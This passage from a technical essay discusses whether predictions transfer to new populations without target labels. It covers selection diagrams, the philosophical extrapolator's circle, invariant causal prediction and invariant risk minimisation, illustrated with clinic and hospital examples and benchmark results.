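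| What changed | Accuracy using colour | Accuracy using shape |
|---|---|---|
| How colours follow labels | 10% | 75% |
| How labels follow shapes | 90% | 25% |

Someone who knows how the labels were assigned could easily say which diagram is right.

### Does a diagram only move the problem?

A selection diagram replaces one broad claim about P(y|x) with separate claims about mechanisms. Label shift holds at the clinics only if they use equivalent tests with the same threshold and the disease produces the marker equally often in both groups of patients. A laboratory technician can confirm or dispute the claim about the tests without knowing anyone's diagnosis. A specialist might dispute the claim about the marker because the new clinic sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease. The diagram would then need another selection node on the marker, and the 72% would no longer follow.

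Pearl and Bareinboim consider this openness a major benefit. They think researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions attract criticism. A diagram also shows which variables to measure. In the smoking example, it shows that the first clinic needs to record who smokes. Larger diagrams can show that some variables aren't worth recording.

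However, unlabelled target data do not establish that the diagram is correct. They can sometimes refute it. For example, a positive rate below 30% would refute pure label shift. But "marker → disease" and "disease → marker" can each reproduce any table of the two variables, so such a table cannot show which direction is right.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises a related objection, the *extrapolator's circle*. Justifying the transfer of a result to a new population may require knowing so much about that population that the answer could have been learned there directly. In one of his examples, extra lessons help pupils in one place, but elsewhere they carry a stigma and make results worse. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons is useful only if the lessons work the same way in both places, and checking that requires studying the new population.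 Khosrowi is criticising a method that economists use to reweight experimental results, but the objection applies equally to leaving a selection node out of a causal diagram.

For the exposure marker, the reasoning is almost circular, because leaving the selection node off the disease means assuming that exposure is equally harmful at both clinics, which is nearly the same as assuming that P(disease | marker) is stable. For the symptom marker, the assumption is instead about how the test behaves in sick and healthy people, and the clinic uses it to calculate something it didn't know, that a positive patient's chance of disease has fallen from 75% to 25%.

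Defenders of the causal approach reply that escaping the circle is the wrong standard. Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, argues that we already have a satisfactory account of when it is right to predict an effect in a new population. Some of these predictions are deductions from stated premises, and he thinks it is a mistake to demand that they also escape the circle. Pearl (2016), in *External Validity and Extrapolations*, goes further and says there is now "an elegant and complete solution". Pearl and Bareinboim are more guarded in their earlier paper. They concede that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than drawing a diagram for one of them, but add that any causal study without experiments relies on similar judgement.

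The solution is complete in the sense that it finds a formula for a causal effect from a selection diagram whenever one exists. Completeness doesn't answer Khosrowi's objection, which is to the premises. If the diagram is unsupported, a conclusion drawn from it is no better than a guess, even when the deduction is valid. How serious the circularity is therefore depends on whether anyone can learn about the relevant mechanism without target labels. The second clinic can find out which test kit it uses without diagnosing any patients. Without diagnoses, it would be much harder to show that a solvent is as harmful to its patients as to the first clinic's.

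## How could the needed causal knowledge be had without knowing the answer?

The extrapolator's circle comes from a dispute about animal experiments. Researchers test chemicals on rats because testing them on people would be unethical, but the results are useful only if rats and people respond alike. Critics ask how anyone could establish that without first finding out how people respond. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, traces the objection to Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks in 1996. The philosopher Daniel Steel then elaborated it in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Applied to any source and target, the argument has four premises:

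1. A result from the source is evidence about the target only if the same mechanism is at work in both.
2. Nobody should rely on the result without good reason to think that the mechanism is the same.
3. Getting such a reason requires tracing the whole mechanism in the target.
4. Anyone who has traced the whole mechanism in the target knows the answer there without the source.

If all four are true, the source result is either unjustified or unnecessary.

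The simplest reply rejects premise 2. Steel calls it *simple induction*, the rule that a result carries over unless someone has a reason to think otherwise. On this view, the second clinic could tell its marker-positive patients that they have a 75% chance of disease unless someone had a reason to doubt that figure. Trott points out that people who know little about a target also know of few reasons for doubt, so simple induction seems most justified where people know least. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, accepts it for effects so large that differences between people hardly matter, such as a parachute's effect on surviving a fall. For other effects, he sees a dilemma. If any reason for doubt can block the inference, nobody can ever make it, because two populations always differ somehow. If only compelling reasons count, people will make many bad inferences.

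### Comparing only some of the stages

Steel rejects premise 3. In his method, *comparative process tracing*, researchers first work out the mechanism in the source by looking for the traces it should leave. They then compare source and target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. Late stages are the most useful, because differences at earlier stages show up there. In his 2019 paper, Khosrowi illustrates the method with a chain that leads from exposure to a chemical (C) to cancer (Y):

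C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose the two populations are most likely to differ at Z and E, and that the chemical can cause cancer only through E. Then it is enough to compare how exposure changes E in each population, without observing Z in the target. If exposure changes E in the target as it does in the source, any differences at the stages between exposure and E don't stop that effect. But this comparison does not test the last step, from E to cancer, or the assumption that no route bypasses E.

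The second clinic could try this if the marker records exposure to a solvent. Suppose the solvent causes the disease by damaging DNA. At the first clinic, 90% of exposed patients and 15% of the others have the damage. Five in six patients with the damage have the disease, and nobody else does. This reproduces the first clinic's table:

P(disease | positive) = 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75

P(disease | negative) = 0.15 × 5/6 = 0.125

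The second clinic can test exposed patients for DNA damage without diagnosing anyone. If only 60% have the damage, an exposed patient's chance of disease is 0.6 × 5/6 = 50%, so the clinic has learned without labels that the correlation has changed. If 90% have it, the solvent damages DNA as often as at the first clinic. In both cases, the clinic has to assume that five in six patients with the damage are sick. If the true share were half that, an exposed patient's chance of disease would be 37.5% even if the DNA results matched the first clinic's. The method is compatible with the impossibility proof because flipping the labels changes the link between damage and disease, which the clinic hasn't observed.

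Steel also proved a theorem about what such a comparison can establish. According to *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), the theorem assumes that a factor makes an outcome more likely in the source, and that the mechanism has no routes with opposite effects. Under these assumptions, the factor also makes the outcome more likely in the target if and only if some individuals there have the mechanism in working order. The second clinic could conclude that the solvent makes some of its patients ill, but not that 75% of exposed patients are sick. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show which mechanism the target has.

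Reiss objects that the method requires too much knowledge. Biologists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand how, even in laboratory animals, and social mechanisms are harder to understand. Social mechanisms can also change when someone acts on them. Steel describes a Malaysian village where an irrigation project made two rice harvests a year possible. Everyone gained at first, but landowners had to harvest quickly between crops, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and poorer villagers lost wages. A prediction based on an accurate account of the village economy before the project would have been wrong.

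### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Liver cancer was more common in people exposed to aflatoxin B1, a particularly potent type. However, many people in the populations studied also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer, so the virus might have been the cause. Researchers could not experiment on people, and they wanted to know whether people respond to aflatoxin more like rats or more like mice.

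The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. Phase I was similar in rats, mice and people, though faster in mice. In phase II, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rats' liver cells, the poison then bound to DNA wherever the base guanine was present, forming complexes called *DNA adducts*. These cells had unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaced a guanine–cytosine pair. The same mutation appeared in cultures of human cells. It also appeared in the active cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats, but not in those of unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for people than the mouse.

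Human cells contained considerably more adducts than rat cells, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit for the effect in people. But Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, so the setting might explain the difference.

The researchers used cell cultures in place of the early stages of the missing human experiment. For the last stage, from mutation to tumour, they had data from the rats and from people who had already been exposed. Khosrowi stresses that the human data recorded both exposure and cancer, and that the two remained associated after accounting for hepatitis B. In effect, the researchers had labelled data from the target domain and lacked only an experiment. They wanted to know whether aflatoxin had caused cancers that doctors had already seen, which Khosrowi calls *attributive* extrapolation. The method's best-known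 success is therefore not evidence that it works without labels.

In *predictive* extrapolation, neither the intervention nor its effect has occurred in the target. Khosrowi gives the example of handing out insecticide-treated bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets have to hang over beds to work, but in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has owned one, existing data can't show how people would use them. He suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents how they would use the nets. Residents might misjudge their own behaviour or say whatever gets them free nets. But interviews at least avoid circularity, because even many interviews couldn't establish how much malaria the nets would prevent.

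The second clinic has both exposed and unexposed patients, so unlike the planners, it can compare the early stages in the two groups. But it has less information than the aflatoxin researchers, who knew which people had cancer.

When the target is an institution, people can sometimes make it resemble the source. Before the US government auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994, experimenters tested different auction rules in a laboratory, and the real auction used the rules that had worked best. The second clinic could similarly buy the first clinic's test kit and adopt its definition of the disease, but it could not change how its patients' bodies respond to the solvent.

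### When does source evidence become redundant?

Khosrowi revises premise 4. Information about the target can make the source result redundant without tracing the whole mechanism, as long as it supports the conclusion well enough by itself. He therefore prefers to call the problem the *extrapolator's bind*, and argues that relevance comes in degrees.

Source evidence can change the conclusion. If half of the first clinic's patients with DNA damage were sick, rather than five in six, the second clinic would estimate an exposed patient's chance of disease at 45% instead of 75%. So the first clinic's data still matter a great deal after the second clinic has tested for damage. Source evidence can also strengthen a conclusion without changing it. If the second clinic already had weak evidence that the solvent was harmful, good evidence from a similar clinic would make it more confident.

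For Khosrowi, an extrapolation succeeds if it meets four conditions:

- Informativeness: it gives the kind of conclusion that was wanted.
- Justification: the evidence and assumptions support the conclusion strongly enough.
- Accuracy: the conclusion is close enough to the truth.
- Relevance: the source evidence still contributes enough to the conclusion.

How much is enough depends on the case, including how much harm a mistake would do. The conditions are also hard to meet together, because a more precise conclusion usually requires more information about the target, so the source contributes less. Accuracy can be checked only afterwards, so a clinic that never diagnoses its patients can't find out whether it succeeded.

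His main criticism is of methods that promise numerical answers, such as the economists' reweighting of experimental results. Suppose that the effect of smaller classes on test scores depends on teacher quality, W:

effect = b + g × W

In the experiment, b is 2 points, g is 1 and the teachers' average quality is 4, so smaller classes raise scores by 2 + 1 × 4 = 6 points. In the target, the average quality is 1, and reweighting predicts a gain of 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 points. This is right only if b and g are the same there. If g were −1 in the target, the gain would be 1 point. The direct way to check g is to change class sizes in the target under teachers of different quality, but that would also measure the effect of smaller classes and make the original experiment unnecessary.

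Khosrowi thinks the same problem affects Pearl and Bareinboim's causal diagrams. The diagrams require knowledge of shared mechanisms that is rarely available, and he argues that someone who had this knowledge could often work out the effect from the target alone.

Marcellesi defends these methods by arguing that they only specify when an inference is permitted, and that finding the evidence is a separate task. Khosrowi replies that dividing the work doesn't help if the evidence required makes the source redundant. But the required evidence doesn't always make the source redundant. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example of the cholesterol drug, the survey of the new population doesn't record heart disease, so the calculation still depends on the trial. However, the calculation lacks evidence that a given cholesterol level is as dangerous in the new population as in the trial.

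Redundancy is also a different kind of failure from error. It disappoints those who paid for the experiment, but a clinic that learned the answer from its own patients still has the answer it needed. Without target labels, the greater risk is relying on a similarity that nobody has checked.

### Starting from the target

Reiss would drop the idea of first establishing a result in a source population and then asking whether it has *external validity*, meaning that it holds elsewhere. He points out that both steps are uncertain. If q is the probability that the source finding is right and r the probability that it carries over, this approach is worthwhile only if q × r is greater than p, the reliability of the best direct study of the target population. If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, q must be above about 0.82.

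Reiss proposes starting with a hypothesis about the target and asking what evidence would support it or rule out the alternatives. This amounts to rejecting premise 1, because animal results can then be evidence about people even if the mechanisms differ. He cites a principle from the International Agency for Research on Cancer that every known human carcinogen adequately tested on animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a chemical causes cancer in people, we should expect a positive animal test. He thinks such a result supports the hypothesis but is not enough to justify it.

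Animal results can also show researchers what to look for. Vinyl chloride gave rats and mice angiosarcoma of the liver, and doctors later found the same cancer in exposed people. This cancer is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the association.

This approach works well for researchers who can observe outcomes in the target. For vinyl chloride, the human cancers were the decisive evidence, and the second clinic has no comparable evidence. The agency's principle also depends on chemicals whose effects on people were already known, and applying it to a new chemical is an inference from old cases to a new one.

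Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher, accepts extrapolation but wants its assumptions stated. Khosrowi explains that, in her *Argument Theory of Evidence*, a good extrapolation is a valid argument with true premises, including the source result and the necessary similarities between the populations. Her examples usually have modest conclusions, for instance that a policy will have some effect on at least some people.

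Steel objects that Cartwright's approach is only simple induction, which would mean that she rejects premise 2. *How to Move across the Boundaries?* (陳, 2015) compares Steel's mechanisms with Cartwright's *capacities*, a cause's stable powers to produce effects, and concludes instead that the two approaches rest on the same ground. If so, Cartwright also accepts that similarity needs support and denies only that this requires the whole mechanism. The second clinic needs the premise that DNA damage is as likely to go with disease among its own patients as among the first clinic's. The dispute makes little difference there, because neither philosopher offers a way to establish this premise without diagnoses.

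### Hume's problem and the clinic's problem

This problem may look like an old philosophical puzzle. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume distinguishes relations of ideas from matters of fact. Thought alone can establish that three times five is half of thirty, but not that bread will be nourishing tomorrow. Past meals are evidence about tomorrow's only if the future resembles the past, and it would be circular to argue that it will because it always has. Reiss notes that this can be seen as a problem of external validity in which source and target are the same system at different times.

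Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, describes Hume as concluding that no rule of inductive inference can be justified. Statistics doesn't avoid this problem, because the rule that evidence supports hypotheses according to the laws of probability would itself need a justification (Norton, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*).

His own answer is that there are no universal rules to justify. In his *material theory*, facts about a particular subject justify inferences about it. For example, a chemist can measure the melting point of one pure sample of an element and generalise to the rest, because pure samples of an element melt at the same temperature. An inference of the same form from one lump of wax to other waxes would be unreliable, because waxes are mixtures of different substances.

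One objection is that these facts also rest on induction, so the problem returns. Norton (2013) replies in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction* that this objection assumes an "unsustainable, hierarchical empiricism" about how evidence supports conclusions. Bartha (2020) raises the more practical difficulty that, in arguments by analogy, the fact meant to justify the inference is typically a conjecture.

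On Norton's view, the second clinic needs a particular fact, not a proof that nature is uniform. This could be that five in six of its patients with DNA damage have the disease. If that is true, the inference is good. But if the clinic is only guessing that it's true, it hasn't verified that the correlation is stable.

Part of the second clinic's difficulty is common to all induction. Even the first clinic, which has diagnosed every patient, can't prove that the marker will mean the same thing next year. But it will find out if it keeps diagnosing patients. The second clinic has no labels, so it can't correct itself this way. It is also uncertain about patients it has already tested, and it knows that they differ from the first clinic's.

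Even if the second clinic trusted induction completely and accepted that regularities found at the first clinic continue elsewhere, it would still have to choose which to treat as stable, P(disease | marker) or P(marker | disease). The fall in positive tests means that at least one of them has changed.

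## Can success across several labelled domains stand in for target labels?

A third clinic that had diagnosed all its patients could help the second clinic decide which probability to treat as unchanged. Suppose 42% of the third clinic's patients test positive. If P(disease | marker) is the same there as at the first clinic, 75% of those who test positive are sick. If P(marker | disease) is the same instead and only the prevalence differs, 43% of them are sick. The third clinic can count how many are sick. A result of 75% would mean that P(disease | marker) had held across one change of clinic, and many people would expect it to hold across another. If it did, the rule would be right 83% of the time at the second clinic. A result of 43% would suggest that the rule is right 72% of the time there.

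Machine-learning researchers call this strategy *domain generalisation*. They look for a relation that is the same across several labelled source domains and expect it to hold in the next. Ordinary training instead pools the sources and looks for the model with the lowest average error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) objects that pooling discards information about what changes between domains. In its example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and in 90% of those from another. The pooled photographs show only that a green background is a good sign of a cow, while separating them by country shows that this link varies.

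### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP). It assumes that the domains may differ in any way except one: nothing changes the mechanism that produces the label from its direct causes. The relation between those causes and the label is then the same in every domain. ICP works backwards from this fact:

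1. For every possible set of features, test whether its relation to the label is the same in all the labelled domains. A quick version fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same average and spread in each domain.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining set.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, ICP returns only direct causes with at least 95% probability. This is because the full set of direct causes passes its test with at least 95% probability, and whenever it passes, the last step cannot return anything outside it.

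With a single domain there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set passes and ICP returns no predictors. With the first and third clinics, there are two domains to compare. If the probability of disease at both is 75% with the marker and 12.5% without it, about 39% of the third clinic's patients are sick, compared with half of the first clinic's. The empty set fails because the prevalence differs, but the marker passes, so ICP returns the marker. If the marker is a symptom and the prevalence has changed, both sets fail, which is a useful warning because a change in prevalence that doesn't come through the marker violates ICP's assumption.

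Peters and colleagues think researchers can often verify that nobody has intervened on the label. This is plausible for one of their applications, in which experimenters knock out particular genes and measure the activity of others. Verification is harder in a hospital, where patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded. ICP's guarantee is also limited to causes in the labelled domains and does not cover accuracy in the next one. ICP may find only some of the causes, and an incomplete set may not have a stable relation to the label.

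### Learning what to compare

ICP needs features that could be causes, and a single pixel of a photograph is not a plausible cause of anything. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, learns a representation instead. It looks for one on which the same final classifier is the best possible in every source domain. The practical version minimises

sum over source domains of [error + λ × slope²]

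The slope is the rate at which a domain's error changes when one scales all the predictions up or down slightly. If it isn't zero, some rescaling would improve the predictions in that domain, so the classifier is not the best one there. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

Their worked example has one cause and one effect of the label:

x₁ → y → x₂

Here y equals x₁ plus noise, and x₂ equals y plus noise of variance 1. The noise in y has variance 10 in one source domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions are:

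| Features used | Variance of the noise in y | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Both | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| x₁ only | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| x₁ only | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

Only the rule based on x₁ has the same weight in both domains. ICP would miss this rule because the spread of its errors differs between the domains. If x₂ were stuck at a million in a new domain, the rule that uses both features would predict more than 900,000, while the rule based on x₁ would be unaffected. But wherever x₂ works as it did in the source domains, ignoring it multiplies the squared error by more than ten. Subbaswamy and colleagues' stable predictors involve the same trade-off.

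### Two hospitals with the same scanner

A relation can hold in every source for a reason that has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are sick, and a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Both hospitals also use the same model of portable scanner, which leaves a faint stripe on its scans, and they use it mostly for patients too ill to leave their beds. At both hospitals, the stripe appears on the scans of 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Even if the hospitals differ in many other respects, such as their patients' ages, the stripe passes any test of invariance between them. It is also the better predictor, since diagnosing by the stripe is right 90% of the time and diagnosing by the shadow is right 80% of the time.

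A third hospital scans everyone on a fixed machine that leaves no stripes. The stripe rule classifies all of its patients as healthy, so if half of them are sick, the rule is right half the time. At a fourth hospital, which uses the portable scanner mainly for healthy people at outreach clinics, the rule might be right only 10% of the time. Labelled scans from a hospital with different scanning habits would reveal the problem, but more scans from the first two hospitals wouldn't.

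*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many source domains IRM needs in a model with two groups of features. The *invariant* features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of the *environmental* features to the label varies between domains. If everything is linear, IRM finds the right predictor, which uses only the invariant features, when there are more source domains than environmental features, apart from special coincidences. With fewer domains, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower error in the source domains, so IRM selects it over the right one even with unlimited data from each source.

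With two environmental features and two labelled hospitals, a combination of the features can look invariant and still fail at a new hospital. Suppose that at one hospital the features average 3 and 1 among the sick, and −3 and −1 among the healthy. At the other, they average 1 and 3 among the sick, and −1 and −3 among the healthy. The random variation is the same everywhere. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum looks invariant because it averages 4 among the sick and −4 among the healthy at both hospitals. At a new hospital where both features average −2 among the sick, the sum averages −4 among them, as it did among the healthy at the first two. A third labelled hospital would normally reveal that the sum is not invariant. But with three environmental features, some other combination would look invariant across all three hospitals. Photographs could have thousands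 of environmental features, and few collections have thousands of domains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the representation can be non-linear, having many source domains does not guarantee that a predictor will work in a new one. They construct a predictor that does not use the environmental features on cases typical of the source domains but uses them everywhere else. With 500 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training case in six million, so the training objective is almost the same for both. In a sufficiently distant domain, it uses the environmental features for almost every case, and if their correlation with the label has reversed there, it can be wrong about 97% of the time. To prevent this, the source domains would have to cover the range of possible domains, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training would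 then do just as well.

### Domains as a random sample

One way to justify generalising from several labelled domains to a new one is to assume that all of them are random draws from the same population. Suppose someone fixes a rule in advance, picks n hospitals at random from a large population, and uses their labels to measure the rule's error at each. The target is one more random pick. It is equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 hospitals are ranked by error, so the chance that the rule does worse there than at every labelled hospital is at most 1/(n + 1). This bound is one in three with two labelled hospitals, and lowering it to 5% takes 19.

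Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers make the same assumption when they tune a method by holding out each source domain in turn. According to *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), the usual image collections sample only four or six domains each, too few for a meaningful comparison of how methods perform in unusually bad domains.

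Real target domains are rarely chosen at random. A company may try its model in a new country because that country is different, and next year's patients are not a random sample of past years' patients. Hospitals that buy from the same supplier aren't independent either, so 19 of them with the same portable scanner provide little more evidence about stripes than one would. Even when the sampling is random, the 5% applies to hospitals in general. Staff at the second clinic already know that far fewer of their patients test positive than at the first, and the rule may do unusually badly at clinics like that.

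Without random sampling, one has to know that the target differs only in mechanisms that also varied among the sources. A selection diagram can represent this knowledge, but someone has to supply it. Choosing more varied sources makes the assumption more plausible. However, according to *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), requiring invariance in each additional domain shrinks the set of features that qualify, and the discarded features may have been good predictors in many domains.

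### Using invariant features to check other models

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several labelled sources with unlabelled target data. The aim is to find *conditionally invariant components*, features whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain. Label shift holds for these components even if other features change in other ways, so the components can be used to make the usual correction for changed label proportions.

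They can also expose a failing model without target labels. Suppose we know that a classifier based on the components is wrong on 10% of target cases, and another model gives a different answer on 40% of them. The other model must then be wrong on at least 30%.

Wu and colleagues distinguish components that are invariant across the sources from those that are also invariant in the target, and their guarantees require invariance in the target. They argue that features which stay the same across varied sources are likely to stay the same in the target too. The stripe is a case where this fails. It is conditionally invariant across the first two hospitals, where the stripe rule has an error of 10%. At the fourth hospital, if stripes and shadows are unrelated among patients with the same disease status, the stripe and shadow rules disagree about 74% of patients. The check would give the shadow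 rule an error of at least 64%, but its actual error is 20%, and the stripe rule's is 90%.

### Do invariant predictors beat ordinary ones?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the best-known comparison in 2020. They trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, holding out each domain in turn as the target. They compared nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training, using the same network architectures and tuning effort for each. When they tuned on held-out source cases, average accuracy in the target domains was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method.

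One collection consists of the red and green digits that Jalaldoust and colleagues also used, where colour goes with the label in two domains and against it in a third. IRM's inventors designed it for this kind of problem, and its success depended on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the source domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
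| Each source domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled cases from the target domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM clearly won only when the researchers used target labels to tune it. This makes sense when the third domain is the target, because colour is a good predictor in both sources. A setting that makes the network ignore colour lowers its accuracy on source cases, so anyone who tunes on those cases will reject it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that in the domain with reversed colours, ordinary training was 21.1% accurate and IRM 21.5%. Twelve other methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, and the paper's own method reached 59.9%.

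Networks pre-trained on web-scale data have since raised scores on these benchmarks greatly. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues consider it unclear whether the specialised methods have improved as well. In medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a significant advantage for such methods only when the researchers added an extremely strong misleading correlation. Models trained in the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. The specialised methods did better, but still much worse than a model trained on data without it.

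### Causal features in sixteen tasks

These comparisons leave open whether the idea is wrong or the algorithms fail to find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, therefore chose the causes by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural domains such as different groups of people. For each task they used existing research to pick features that almost certainly affect the outcome, and then a larger set of "arguably causal" ones. Of the 25 features for predicting diabetes, for example, they classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was among the features that diabetes makes more likely.

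The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main results. Within the margin of error, models using every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the source domains and in the new ones. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features learned so little that they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Their accuracy was also no more stable across domains, and in seven tasks it fell significantly more than that of models using every feature. Adding effects of the outcome to its causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where the researchers could try it.

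The algorithms did no better than the hand-picked causes. In the eight tasks with enough domains to run them, IRM and four similar methods never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. ICP returned no features in five of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task and found almost none that clearly beat the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the most obviously causal features in the study.

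Nastl and Hardt say that their results contradict the belief that causal theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself. They conclude that for such data one "might as well train the best possible model on all available features".

### Why the results need not conflict

Causal theory doesn't guarantee that an incomplete set of causes will have a stable relation to the outcome, and surveys seldom record every cause. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were the ones whose relation to the outcome had changed most between domains. For many of the other features, that relation had hardly changed, so it isn't surprising that including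 them helped Nastl and Hardt's full models on these tasks.

Hidden factors can explain both observations. In the clinic where smoking affected the marker and the disease, P(disease | marker) depended on how many patients smoked. Adding stained fingers as a proxy for smoking would make the prediction more accurate and more stable, even though they don't cause the disease. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general. In one of its simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every domain but appears to fall with it in the pooled data, because a hidden factor differs between domains. IRM also learned the wrong direction, but giving the model a summary of each domain's inputs, such as their average, recovered the right one. Such a summary needs no target labels, but it helps only if the hidden factor affects the inputs in the same way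 in the new domain.

Slides for a later version, *When Shifts Happen*, report that boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new domains with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A simple neural network did slightly worse with all features (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%). Most of the benefit thus came from including plausible causes that a strict selection had left out.

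Features can also be stable without being causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom looks but may leave another unaffected. Adding the unaffected symptom to a model that uses the causes of cancer makes it more accurate and keeps it stable, but this requires knowing which symptom is unaffected.

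How far the domains differ matters as well. Machlanski and colleagues simulated a label that depends on one causal feature, several features they call non-causal, and noise. In training, the non-causal features contribute with strength s = 1. They then tested models at s = 1, where the model with all features won, and at s = −1, where the model with only the causal feature won. The turning point is easy to calculate. Let the features be independent, and let the non-causal ones contribute as much variance in training as the noise, which has variance 1. The mean squared errors are then 1 + (1 − s)² with all features and 1 + s² with the causal feature alone:

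| Strength s in the target | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The causal model performs better only when the unstable relation has lost more than half its strength. In many of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, it had probably lost much less. Without target labels, s cannot be estimated from the data, because the features have the same distribution whatever its value. Choosing the better model therefore requires a judgement about how much the correlation has changed.

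A similar criticism applies to the image benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ordinary training wins on many of them because their target domains contain no harmful shift in the misleading correlations. If so, those benchmarks don't test the failure that invariant methods are meant to prevent. Average accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on a misleading correlation. For example, a model that relies on grass to recognise cows might identify 95% of cows in fields and 20% of cows on beaches. If nine cows in ten are in fields, its accuracy is still 87.5%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that mixing such cases in one test set can make misleading correlations look rare.

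The choice of score matters for the same reason. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its invariance method was only competitive with others on average across domains, but beat them all in the worst domain. A company that deploys a model in hundreds of places might care most about the average. But the second clinic needs the model to work in one place, and a good average over other clinics doesn't help if that place happens to be the worst.

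### Causes inside a language model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), features with a distinctive causal role in producing a language model's answer predicted its correctness on new kinds of prompt better than features chosen without regard to causation. The features were quantities inside the model, and the label was whether the answer was correct. Researchers can test the causal role of an internal quantity by changing it directly and observing the effect on the answer. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions.

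This is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results, because the conditions are much closer to what the theory requires. The network's weights are the same for old and new prompts, so the mechanism that turns internal quantities into answers cannot change as a labour market can. The researchers also did not have to guess from the literature which features were causes.

Even with fixed weights, new prompts may activate other parts of the network, and a quantity that controlled the answers to the old prompts may then have little influence. An explanation of how a model works on one set of prompts therefore needs separate justification on another. Researchers can investigate part of this without labels, by repeating their interventions on the new prompts and checking whether the answers still respond. Those experiments show how the model arrives at its answers, but checking whether the same process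 still leads to correct ones requires knowing the correct answers.

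## Can a method certify its predictions or refuse?

Most of the methods described so far give an answer for any target domain, however little it resembles the source. A method that may refuse has an easier task, because it only needs to be right when it answers. It can refuse to answer for a whole target domain or for individual cases within it.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole domain

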